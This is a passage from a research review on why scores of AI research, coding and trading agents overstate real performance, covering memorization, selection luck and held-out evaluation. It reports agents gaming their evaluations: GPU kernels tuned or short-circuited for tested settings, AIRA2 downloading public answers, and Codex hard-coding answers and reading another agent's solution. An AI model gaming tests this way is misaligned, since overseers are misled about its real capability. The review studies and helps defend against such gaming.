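*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that a drop after the cutoff doesn't by itself show memorization, because the market has changed too. Li and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't depend on comparing periods. They altered the prices, news and indicators that the agents received for past dates, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent recalling history would produce this result, but so would one that makes little use of its inputs or nearly always recommends buying.

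Wang tested what a model remembers separately from what it uses. Wang first asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For windows after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25. Wang then asked for forecasts from the same market data with and without the companies' names. The names didn't help, though they should have if the model had been drawing on its memory. Trading agents that saw real names and dates earned an average of 1.3 points more than those that saw aliases, mainly because they held more stock. In this setting, memory therefore produced little or no false profit, though the model might use it more with a different prompt.

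In *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), Ye, Han and colleagues conclude more broadly that nobody should treat the published profits of such agents as evidence that they would work in real markets. (Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain.) harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, quotes their argument that public evidence can't yet separate forecasting ability from contamination, ignored trading costs and the noise of short samples. Even a clean test would leave other problems, since a model's confident language is not a probability anyone can trade on. Ye, Han and colleagues would use language models to extract information from news and company filings, and separate programs to make forecasts and decide the size of each trade.

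Costs alone can matter as much as a leak. *The Alpha Illusion*, by Xu and colleagues, cites a reproduction in which TradingAgents, a well-known agent system, traded five stocks for a year. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. With one year of data, the standard error is about 1, so neither figure is evidence of skill.

### Gamed speedups and overfit ones

Gaming is easier to identify in code optimization because a researcher can read the winning program and see why it scored well. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. A loop ran for 10 to 15 rounds, measuring each kernel's speed on a few settings, such as particular input sizes, and keeping a new kernel only if it was faster. Gallego then measured the winner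 on one setting the loop had never used.

In 53 cases the winner was at least 5% faster than the original program on the tested settings. In 16 of those (30%), the gain didn't carry over to the held-out setting. Nobody had told the models to cheat. Gallego examined the 16 failures and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming, at the cost of speed | 9 | Tuned for the tested settings, with little or no gain elsewhere |
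| Gaming, at the cost of correctness | 2 | Fast on the tested settings, wrong elsewhere |
| Ordinary overfitting | 3 | A general method that happened to suit the test data |
| No fault | 2 | The original was already near the hardware's limit on the held-out setting |

A gamed kernel typically recognizes the tested settings and runs a special routine for them, and a neglected routine for everything else. One such kernel ran 8 times as fast as the original on the tested settings but 10% slower on the held-out setting. An overfit kernel treats all settings the same way. One used a method that worked well when the data were spread evenly, but its sevenfold gain shrank to 2% when a few values dominated.

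The line between gaming and overfitting isn't always sharp. Gallego counts one kernel as gamed even though it had no special case for the tested settings. Its rewritten routine happened to be fast on those settings but ran at a third of the original speed on the held-out one. Others might call that overfitting. Special routines can also be good engineering. One model wrote a separate routine for every setting in the task description, tuned them all equally, and produced a real improvement. The gamed kernels were a problem because the task asked for a program that worked well in general.

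Selection luck explains almost none of the gamed kernels' apparent speedups. Gallego's timing noise was below 1% on the tasks limited by computing speed, so the best of 15 equally fast kernels would appear less than 2% faster. The 11 gamed kernels appeared 1.09 to 36.5 times as fast as the originals. Gaming also produced the largest speedup in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), 374 times, from a program that skipped the calculation because none of the test inputs required it.

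The 30% figure is rough. Gallego ran each combination of model and task once, on one type of chip, and 16 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 44%. The figure also leaves out some gaming. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and four winners contained special routines for it and passed. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated those searches, the special routines based on it disappeared. On the held-out setting, one model's kernel for the same task fell from 2.3 times the original speed to 0.7 times. Keeping the evaluation outside the agent's reach therefore also means keeping its contents out of the instructions, and even that fails if the agent can guess them from public standards.

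Other studies don't separate the causes. *SpecBench* (2026) labels an optimization as reward hacking, or gaming, whenever it improves the public score without improving the private one. By that rule, a kernel that had reached the hardware's limit would count as a hack. This makes rates of gaming hard to compare across studies, and a high rate could mean that the tests should be better hidden, that the test data should be more varied, or that no fix is needed.

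The counting argument from adaptive data analysis also applies to gaming if the tested settings are drawn at random from the ones that matter. Gallego applied it to a ten-round search that returns only one yes-or-no answer per round. Such a search would need about 530 settings to guarantee that the score is accurate to within a tenth of its range, but a typical task had three.

### Why removing leaks leaves luck in place

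Those who count trials can accept all of this and still reply that luck inflates the best score even when nothing leaks. Without the 5-point leak in the example above, the best of 100 equal candidates still scores 3.2 points too high. Gencay built an evaluation that blocks leakage and still found selection luck to correct in searches of up to 100 candidates. More trials also make a leak more likely. If each candidate has a 1% chance of containing an accidental leak, a search of 100 independent candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one.

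Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading and concluded that controls for leaks and for selection answer different questions. FinMem, one of the systems they reviewed, chose its appetite for risk by taking the setting with the highest return in the test period. Perfectly dated news wouldn't correct that choice. Its developers also repeated their runs and reported a significance test, but neither adjusts for having picked the setting that way. Xu and colleagues found no correction for multiple trials in any of the studies. Nor did any study document, for every model and test period, that the model's training data ended before the test began. (They chose the 18 studies by hand, so these results don't give rates for the whole field.)

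Fixing a leak can increase the effect of luck. The simplest way to keep a model from using memorized prices is to test it only on the months after its training cutoff, and those are few. Of the ten studies in the review that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Over six months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so the best of 100 independent, worthless trading rules would have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 on average. Over five years, that average would be about 1.1.

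## How far machine-learning agents' scores fall on unseen data

Much of the direct evidence on research agents comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent trains models on a competition's data, checks them on examples it has set aside for validation, and submits predictions for a test set it can't see. It usually produces many candidates and submits the one with the best validation score. In 2025 Edan Toledo and colleagues calculated how well such agents would have done if they had always submitted the candidate with the best test score. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, put the gain at 9 to 13 percentage points in the medal rate, the share of runs good enough for at least a bronze medal on the original leaderboard.

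This figure measures how much the agents' choices lowered their scores, not how much their reported scores were inflated. It also overstates that loss, because picking by test score favors candidates that were lucky on the test set. In the first section's example of 100 equally good candidates, picking this way would appear to gain about 3.2 points, although no candidate is better than another. The 9 to 13 points are therefore the most that better selection could have gained.

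Toledo and colleagues also found that performance declined when the search ran longer, which they attributed to overfitting.

### Overfitting or noisy scoring

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team at Meta that includes Toledo, suspected the scoring instead. In the earlier setup, the agent chooses its own validation split for each candidate, computes the score and reports it. For their own agent, AIRA2, which keeps a population of programs and modifies or combines the better ones, they replaced this with four rules:

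1. Split the labeled data once, at random, with 80% for training, 10% for steering the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. Hide the labels of both 10% parts from the agent.
3. Score every candidate outside the agent's workspace, and tell the agent only the score on the steering part.
4. After the search, pick the submission by its score on the last 10%, which played no role until then.

They ran AIRA2 with and without these rules on 30 MLE-bench competitions for 72 hours, using eight GPUs. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entrants the agent beat.

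| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, hidden labels, outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| The agent's own splits and scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The text of *AIRA2* gives the last two differences as 13.0 and 18.4 points, but the figures above come from its results table, where each score has a standard error of about 4. Between 24 and 72 hours, performance kept rising with the rules but stalled without them.

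Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorization of the data, caused the earlier declines. Their evidence is that test performance kept rising even when they picked the submission by its score on the steering part, which the search had been optimizing, and that picking by the untouched 10% instead made little difference.

The experiment doesn't test memorization in the earlier agents, though. Those agents could see their validation labels and train on them, while AIRA2 ran under new rules that hid the labels, so its good behavior isn't evidence of what the earlier agents did.

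"Noise" also covers two different problems here. One is a lucky validation split that makes a mediocre candidate look good, which many researchers would call overfitting to the selection set. The other is faulty scoring code. In one case, a bug gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, so the search could make no further progress. A bug like that belongs with the leaks and gamed metrics of the previous section, since more data wouldn't average it out.

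The rules address both problems at once, so the totals can't show which problem mattered more. Only the fourth rule's effect was measured separately, and it was small. The difference was already 16.5 points after three hours, which is early for a long search to have overfit its selection set, so the self-reported scores were probably misleading from the start.

AIRA2's scores on the steering part may still have been inflated, because a search can find better and better programs while overstating how good each one is. The close agreement between the two ways of picking a winner doesn't settle the question, since the untouched 10% is an equally small sample and choosing the best of many candidates on it also involves selection luck. The agreement rules out severe overfitting, in which the leaders on the steering part would have been poor programs, but well-chosen programs with inflated scores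 would produce the same agreement.

### Why consistent scoring helps

A second MLE-bench study supports the part of the argument about lucky splits. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared methods of organizing an agent's work over 24 hours, using the same language model. For each method, they measured how far the submission with the best self-reported validation score fell short of the one with the best test score.

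The shortfall was 6.8 percentile points when the agent started from scratch each time and the system took the best result. It fell to 1.9 points, the smallest of all the methods compared, when one agent worked in a single long session. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the long session did better because the agent kept using the same validation code, which made its scores comparable.

This is expected from the arithmetic for correlated errors. An unusually easy validation set can decide the winner when each candidate has its own split, as in the experiment by Viakhirev and colleagues, but not when every candidate is scored on the same set.

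Running several agents side by side made the choice harder again. On 14 of the more demanding competitions, Brilliantov and colleagues got these percentile scores:

| Setup | Agent's own choice | Best by test score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three sessions exchanging messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Three agents found better candidates than one, but about half of the advantage disappeared when the system had to pick a winner using validation scores that each agent had computed separately. Part of the larger shortfall is an artifact, because more submissions make it more likely that one scores well on the test set by chance. The confidence intervals are also several points wide.

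The test scores used as ground truth in both MLE-bench studies are not always reliable. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the benchmark's standard preparation scripts gave agents the test answers, or data that revealed them, in three of their 30 competitions. They fixed these scripts for their comparison with other systems and for the 14 competitions above, but the figures of 6.8 and 1.9 come from the unfixed version. They also used NatureBench, where agents try to beat results from published scientific papers. Agents can request their score on the evaluation data as often as they like, and the best score is reported. With its strongest model, their single-session agent beat the published result on 27% of tasks, but this rate was measured on the selection set and not checked on a sealed set.

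Hiding the test labels doesn't help if the answers are on the internet. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues read its programs, they found clean methods in only 6 of those 11. For a set of questions about company finances, the agent downloaded the public answers and looked up each test question, which gave it a perfect score.

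### How much a loop overstates its own progress

Hu and Tang measured score inflation directly, whereas the MLE-bench shortfalls measure lost performance. They studied simpler loops in which a small language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model writes four new versions of its current instruction, and the loop keeps the best if it scores higher than the current one on a fixed selection set. The tasks are TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). Hu and Tang scored the results on 600 questions not used in the loop.

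Their selection model describes one round. The measured gain of rewrite $k$ over the current instruction is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is its true gain, $c$ is an error that all four rewrites share because they face the same opponent on the same questions, and $\eta_k$ is the rewrite's own error. The true gains vary with standard deviation $s$ and the private errors with standard deviation $e$. If the selection set is fresh, the shared error averages zero, and the best-looking of $K$ rewrites overstates its gain by

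$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\; m_K$$

on average, with $m_K$ the expected maximum from the first section (1.03 for four). When all rewrites are equally good, $s$ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier $e \times m_K$. Real differences between rewrites shrink the overstatement, because a rewrite can then win on merit.

With 16 questions, values typical of their runs are a private error of 6.1 points and true gains that vary by 7 points, which give an overstatement of $37.5/9.3 \times 1.03 \approx 4.2$ points. With 256 questions, the private error falls to 1.5 points and the overstatement to 0.3. If the rewrites were equally good, the overstatement would be 6.3 points with 16 questions and 1.6 with 256. A larger selection set therefore reduces the overstatement by more than the square-root rule suggests, once scores on it can separate good candidates from bad ones.

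The formula covers the best rewrite whether or not the loop accepts it. Accepted rewrites have more inflated scores, because most rewrites do harm and a harmful one is accepted only if it scores well by luck. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements. Hu and Tang used separate pilot runs to predict the overstatement of changes accepted in the first round, and their predictions were close on average. The observed overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 questions, against a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 questions, against a predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions.

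For the main study, they wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs began. They finished the analysis script ten minutes later, when 16 runs were complete. While rewriting, the model saw examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each row below averages eight runs per set size, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

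| Task and model | Real gain, 16 questions | Inflation, 16 | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 points | 17.3 points | 24.2 points | 1.4 points |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. On TREC, the loops with 16 questions made large real gains, but their reported accuracy was still about 17 points too high, so AIRA2's rising test performance doesn't show that its scores are accurate. On Banking77, the same loops' scores rose by 12.5 points while their true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

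The other hypotheses were less well supported. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K, where no method gained more than 3.1 points. An earlier, smaller study had suggested that loops with 16 questions would make the model clearly worse on Banking77, but that result did not replicate.

These results fit the small gaps that Bertran and colleagues found in agents with large selection sets. The standard error of an accuracy score is at most 12.5 percentage points with 16 questions, 3.1 with 256 and 0.7 with 5,000. Inflation of one or two standard errors can therefore make a score on 16 questions badly misleading, but is hard to notice in a score on 5,000.

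A weak starting instruction doesn't explain the overstatement either, because it persisted when Hu and Tang restarted the loop from a competent instruction with a newer model. With 16 questions, the reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but true accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the true gain was 4.6.

### Stricter acceptance and a separate audit

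A loop that accepts too many lucky changes might do better with a stricter rule. Hu and Tang tried three alternatives to greedy acceptance, which takes any measured improvement:

- McNemar's test makes the same coin-flip comparison as REUSE, and accepts a change if chance would favor it that strongly less than 5% of the time.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
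- A Bayesian rule uses pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and accepts one if its expected true gain is positive.

If errors are independent, the Bayesian rule accepts a rewrite when its measured gain exceeds $-\mu e^2/s^2$, where $\mu$ is the average true gain of a rewrite. If the average rewrite lowers the true score by 7 points, and $s$ and $e$ are both 7 points, the measured gain must exceed 7 points. With four times as many questions, $e$ halves and the threshold drops to 1.75 points.

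Over whole runs, neither the Bayesian rule, select-then-confirm nor McNemar's test beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind on average (95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, finishing 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger one. The test can rarely reach significance with only 16 questions. Across eight runs with the larger model, it accepted one change, while greedy acceptance accepted 19.

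The Bayesian rule did help when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. Its results may differ on a reused set because of lock-in, where a lucky current score raises the bar for challengers. A stricter rule raises that bar further. Lock-in would also explain why the gains from changes accepted later in a run were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the fresh-set model.

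Drawing new questions every round removes the raised bar, but it didn't help in a small trial of three TREC runs with 64 questions. The loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3, because each new draw was another chance that harmful rewrites could score well by luck. Three runs are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that reusing questions has a benefit as well as a drawback.

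An audit set worked much better, but only for reporting the gain. Hu and Tang scored two instructions, the starting one and the one in use after 19 rounds, on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a search with 16 selection questions needs. They then compared several estimates of the gain with the gain on other held-out questions.

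| Estimate of the gain, 16 selection questions | Average bias | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Own scores, shrunk by the selection model | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The audit removes the bias, but a single audit of 64 questions is still noisy. The true gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 points can make it look close to zero or almost twice as large. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. When the loop had 256 selection questions, its own scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-question audit. A small audit is therefore most useful when the selection set is also small.

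### More questions or more tries

With a fixed computing budget, using a larger selection set means testing fewer candidates. Hu and Tang tested two published programs for improving a language model's instructions, and their results show both sides of this tradeoff.

GEPA can use only a set number of scored answers per run, so a smaller validation set allows a longer search. With 16 validation questions, the validation gain on TREC was the 38.8 points mentioned in the first section, but the gain on unseen data was 19.2. With 256 questions, the validation gain was 15.9 points and the gain on unseen data was 18.9. The larger set made the estimate more accurate, if slightly low, but didn't improve the result, because GEPA had found only three candidates within the limit. In longer runs with 2,250 scored answers, it collected 91 candidates with 16 questions and nine with 256. The validation gains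 were 45.0 and 17.0 points, and the gains on unseen data were 18.5 and 19.0.

The other program, MIPROv2, first writes a list of candidate instructions and then searches among them. Hu and Tang gave it almost the same list and 24 trials in both conditions, so the main difference was the number of questions used to score the candidates. On TREC, the version it picked using 256 questions gained 11.4 points, compared with 5.8 using 16. The larger set produced the larger gain in all five pairs of runs.

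Accurate scores improved the choice among given candidates, but in GEPA ten times as much searching made up for poor scores. That may not hold elsewhere, because Hu and Tang studied fairly small models rewriting instructions, on tasks where one good rewrite brings most of the gain. They didn't study agents that write code.

### Agents that write code

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran a loop like Karpathy's on a problem from an app that checks memorization of the Quran. Given an error-prone transcript of a recording, the program has to find which verses the person recited and divide the words among them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each made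 three runs of at most an hour or 30 experiments.

The first study had no held-out set, and its error report showed the correct verses for every mistake. Codex reached an average score of 0.007 and Claude 0.078, where lower is better. Both agents developed much the same method, and Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, which is about when Claude stopped. Codex gained most of its lead after that, largely by hard-coding answers to particular recordings. Its final programs each contained 19 to 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none.

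Askarbekuly and colleagues then made four changes at once. They held out 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the correct answers from the error report, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from one another. They had discarded one Codex run because it used the shared version history to read another agent's unfinished solution. After the changes, the verse numbers disappeared from Codex's programs, but the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

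| Run | Recordings used in the search | Held-out recordings | Held-out, without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Every program did worse on the held-out recordings, and the error of two Codex programs grew about tenfold. Askarbekuly and colleagues report that Codex's average gap was 4.5 times Claude's. Most of that difference comes from one recording that a Codex program wrongly accepted as a recitation. Only two held-out recordings were not recitations, so wrongly accepting one adds 0.5 to a program's error. Without that mistake, the average gaps are 0.064 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude, and three runs each are too few to distinguish them.

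Codex's scores were badly inflated, but its programs were still better at finding and dividing verses. Its average lead on those two parts was 0.049 on the search recordings and 0.036 on the held-out ones, so about three quarters of the lead remained on unseen data. Choosing programs that scored well by luck explains only part of the gap between search and held-out scores. The agents also wrote their rules while looking at the search recordings, and methods generally fit the data they were developed on better than new data.

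The best program has since replaced the app's hand-built one. On the held-out recordings it scored 0.079 against the old program's 0.760, which Askarbekuly and colleagues describe as about ten times better. But a single wrongly accepted recording accounts for 0.5 of the old program's score, and without it the ratio is closer to three. They also picked the winner by its held-out score, so its 0.079 reflects a little luck in the selection.

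*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of six research agents, including Karpathy's *autoresearch*, on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Each agent ran three times per task, for 100 steps each time (324 runs in all). All the agents used the same language model and the same tools for editing and running code. They saw only validation scores, and the benchmark then tested the program with the best validation score. Improvements are on a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's score.

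| Agent | Average test improvement | Average gap between validation and test improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The gaps are 13% to 30% of the improvements, so most of the progress was real. Zou and colleagues ignore the sign of each gap, so a program that scores 0.03 better on the test than in validation counts the same as one that scores 0.03 worse. Random error alone would therefore produce a positive average. The average inflation can't be larger than these gaps, but it could be much smaller. The measure also treats any result below the starting point as zero, which hides part of the drop when a search ends with a worse program than it started with.

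Zou and colleagues used their results on 18 tasks to design a seventh agent, which starts like autoresearch and tries several directions at once when progress stops. It scored 0.208 on the same 18 tasks, a lead of 0.015 over the next agent. Because the researchers reused the tasks adaptively, this lead would be more convincing on new ones.

### Varying set size and search length separately

Researchers still disagree about whether overfitting or noise explains the lower scores, partly because few experiments change one thing at a time. AIRA2's rules changed the split, the access to labels and the scoring together, and GEPA's budget ties the number of candidates to the number of questions. Researchers could tell the possible causes apart by varying the size of the selection set and the length of the search independently, because each cause would produce a different pattern of results.

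| Main cause of inflation | 1,000 trials instead of 100 | Four times as many questions |
|---|---|---|
| Luck among candidates fixed in advance | 1.3 times as large | Half as large, or less |
| Adaptive reuse, as in the majority-vote attack | About 3 times as large | About half as large |
| A leak or a gamed metric | A jump when the search finds it | Little change |

Hu and Tang came closest to this design, since they fixed the number of rounds in their loops and recorded inflation along the way. With 16 questions, inflation beyond the starting instruction's averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, by which time the average number of rewrites tried had risen from about 8 to about 62. Over that range, inflation from luck would grow by a factor of 1.6 for equally good candidates fixed in advance, while inflation from an attack that grows with the square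 root of the number of tries would grow by a factor of 2.8. The observed factor was 1.8. In the late rounds, inflation was 7.2 points with 64 questions and 1.7 points with 256. These results look much more like ordinary selection luck than a search that was learning the selection set, although the many harmful rewrites make the comparison rough.

Nobody has published the same measurements for an agent that edits training code over hundreds of trials. A run of 1,000 trials also gives the results after 10 and 100 trials, so only the set size needs separate runs. Three sizes with 20 runs each, at Karpathy's pace of 12 experiments an hour, would take only about 5,000 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on 60 GPUs. Each run would need its own random selection set, so that one unusually easy set doesn't raise every run's score. Each new record would also be scored on a sealed set of about 10,000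 examples, with the result hidden from the agent.

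## How trading strategies found by agents fare on later data

If a deflated Sharpe ratio or a probability of backtest overfitting can identify lucky trading rules, the rules it rejects should do worse on later prices than the rules it accepts. Two researchers ran such tests on language-model agents in 2026. Each worked alone, with no university or company affiliation, on a system he had built himself, so each set of results depends on one person's code.

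### An agent that records every trial

Gencay had his agent build each trading rule from a list of approved tools instead of writing code. The list offered measures of past prices and volumes, ways to combine them, and several methods of turning a signal into holdings. None of the measures used future data. A program checked each choice immediately and logged every rule the agent backtested. The backtests subtracted commissions, the effect of large orders on prices, and the cost of borrowing shares.

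The main experiment used 453 large US companies. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, searched with prices from 2017 to 2021 and was never shown those from 2022 to 2025. It made 99 valid proposals out of 100, and the comparison strategies brought the logged total to 102 trials. The best rule traded against recent price moves and took account of unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks equally. But the threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, which gave the rule a deflated score of 0.86, below the usual cutoff of 0.95. In 2022–2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it earned 4.7% over the four years, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks.

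The deflation test seems to have predicted this well. Subtracting the threshold from 1.69 leaves about 0.5, which is within one standard error (about 0.5) of the later result, 0.18. However, simply holding the stocks did much better later, even though the same threshold gave it a deflated score of only 0.45. Gencay points out that nobody had searched for this benchmark, so its single-trial score of 0.99 is the right one to use. That is reasonable, but it means readers need to know which strategies came out of a search before they can interpret the score.

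The probability of backtest overfitting was 0.01, too low to suggest a problem. This measure compares ranks within the search period, and a rule could easily stay above the median because most of the other candidates lost money. If all the rules had been equally good and the winner merely lucky, the probability would have been about 0.5. The winner was therefore probably better than its rivals in 2017–2021. Some of its advantage may have disappeared because the market changed, which neither measure can be used to predict.

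### Scores that don't sort the winners

Gencay ran several other searches, including one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and one on 39 exchange-traded funds, which hold shares, bonds, gold, currencies and bitcoin. The table lists the best rule from each search.

| Search | Trials | Sharpe ratio in the search | Deflated score | Probability of overfitting | Later Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
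| GPT-4.1, stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks | About 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, one idea with varied settings | 21 | −0.80 | 0.001 | 0.11 | −0.75 |
| GPT-4.1, five repeated searches | 18 each | – | 0.15 to 0.29 | – | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Agent search on 39 funds | 20 | 0.37 | – | 0.80 | −0.23 |

The deflation test rejected every agent discovery it scored, so these results can't show that it separates good rules from bad ones. The order of the scores doesn't show this either, because the rule with the highest score did worse on later data than all five rules from the repeated searches, which scored 0.29 or less.

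The probability of overfitting was no better at identifying the failures. Gencay counts the probability of 0.80 for the fund search as a successful warning because the winner later lost money. But the winner's Sharpe ratio of 0.37 over ten years was only 1.2 standard errors above zero, which would have convinced few investors even without the warning. He adds that the estimate is coarse with about 20 candidates.

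The deflation test rejected all five rules found by the repeated searches, yet each rule made between 26% and 33% in 2022–2025. This is the most awkward result for the corrections, but it doesn't amount to five wrong rejections. Three of the searches arrived at nearly the same rule, so the five results are closer to two or three observations. Holding the stocks in equal weights had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years, about the same as the rules had. With four years of data, a ratio of 0.65 is only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so the later profits don't establish skill.

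The fund experiment allowed a longer check, with a search period of 2007–2016 and later data from 2017–2025. Gencay called a strategy certified if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio on the later data excluded zero. Unlike deflation, this test doesn't depend on the number of trials. The two strategies that passed were holding a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and holding all 39 funds equally.

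Time-series momentum, which holds assets that have been rising and otherwise keeps cash, did not pass the test, although economists have documented its profits in many markets. It earned 55% over the nine years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but the interval for that ratio ran from −0.13 to 1.24. A portfolio with random weights had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio, 0.55. Both a profit on later data and a failure on this test are therefore weak evidence about whether a rule has skill.

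Gencay also tested a gold-trading system he had used himself and counted it as a single trial. It earned 34% in 2007–2016, then lost 13% over the next nine years while the price of gold more than tripled. That count leaves out any tuning he did before the experiment, so even a complete log of an agent's trials can omit part of the search.

Neither a sealed period nor deflation catches a rule that uses leaked future data. Gencay gave the planted rule mentioned earlier each stock's return for the following day. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period, and its deflated score was 1.00. On later data the ratio rose to 51.5, because the leak was still there. The agent couldn't have built this rule, since its list of tools didn't include the leaking measure. Nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35, but a leak that added 0.5 would pass the same tests and look like a modest, realistic profit.

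### A holdout that opens once

Zhang tried to make a false discovery hard to report in the first place. His system, which mostly tested rules for trading options, works in stages:

1. Before the first trial, the system fixes the data periods, trading costs, number of trials and passing standards. Changing any of them starts a new campaign.
2. The language model proposes a rule by filling in a form, so it can't write code. The system refuses near-copies of earlier rules before they use up a trial.
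3. A rule must pass every test, or gate, on a discovery period. It has to make money after normal costs and after higher ones, trade often enough, and show stable results. A bootstrap that resamples whole weeks must also give a positive lower bound for its profit.
4. At most three rules go on to a validation period. The bootstrap standard gets stricter as the number of rules on this shortlist grows.
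5. After that, the system can open the final holdout once. It writes a permanent receipt first, so a crash uses up the holdout too.

The statistical standard depends only on the shortlist. The best of 50 rules must pass the same discovery gates as a rule tried alone, so the protection against selection luck comes mainly from the later periods.

In one campaign, the model proposed selling options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, on Mondays and Tuesdays, with the options expiring the same day. The seller collects a small payment and loses money if the fund falls far enough by the close. The table shows profit as a percentage of the gap between the trade's two strike prices, the fund prices at which its payoff starts and stops changing.

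| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Average profit per trade | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

In the holdout period, the rule still made money overall and passed eight of nine gates, but the system rejected it because the rule lost money in one half of the period. Zhang notes that a loop that accepted any validation ratio above 3 would have kept it.

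This result shows why a sealed period is useful, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the drop. The validation and holdout periods each lasted about six months. If the ratios are annualized, each has a standard error of about 1.4, so the fall from 3.34 to 0.26 is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. Selling options also produces many small gains and occasional large losses, which makes short samples even less reliable. The rule came from the model's thirteenth run, so counting the trials in one run understates how much searching went into finding it.

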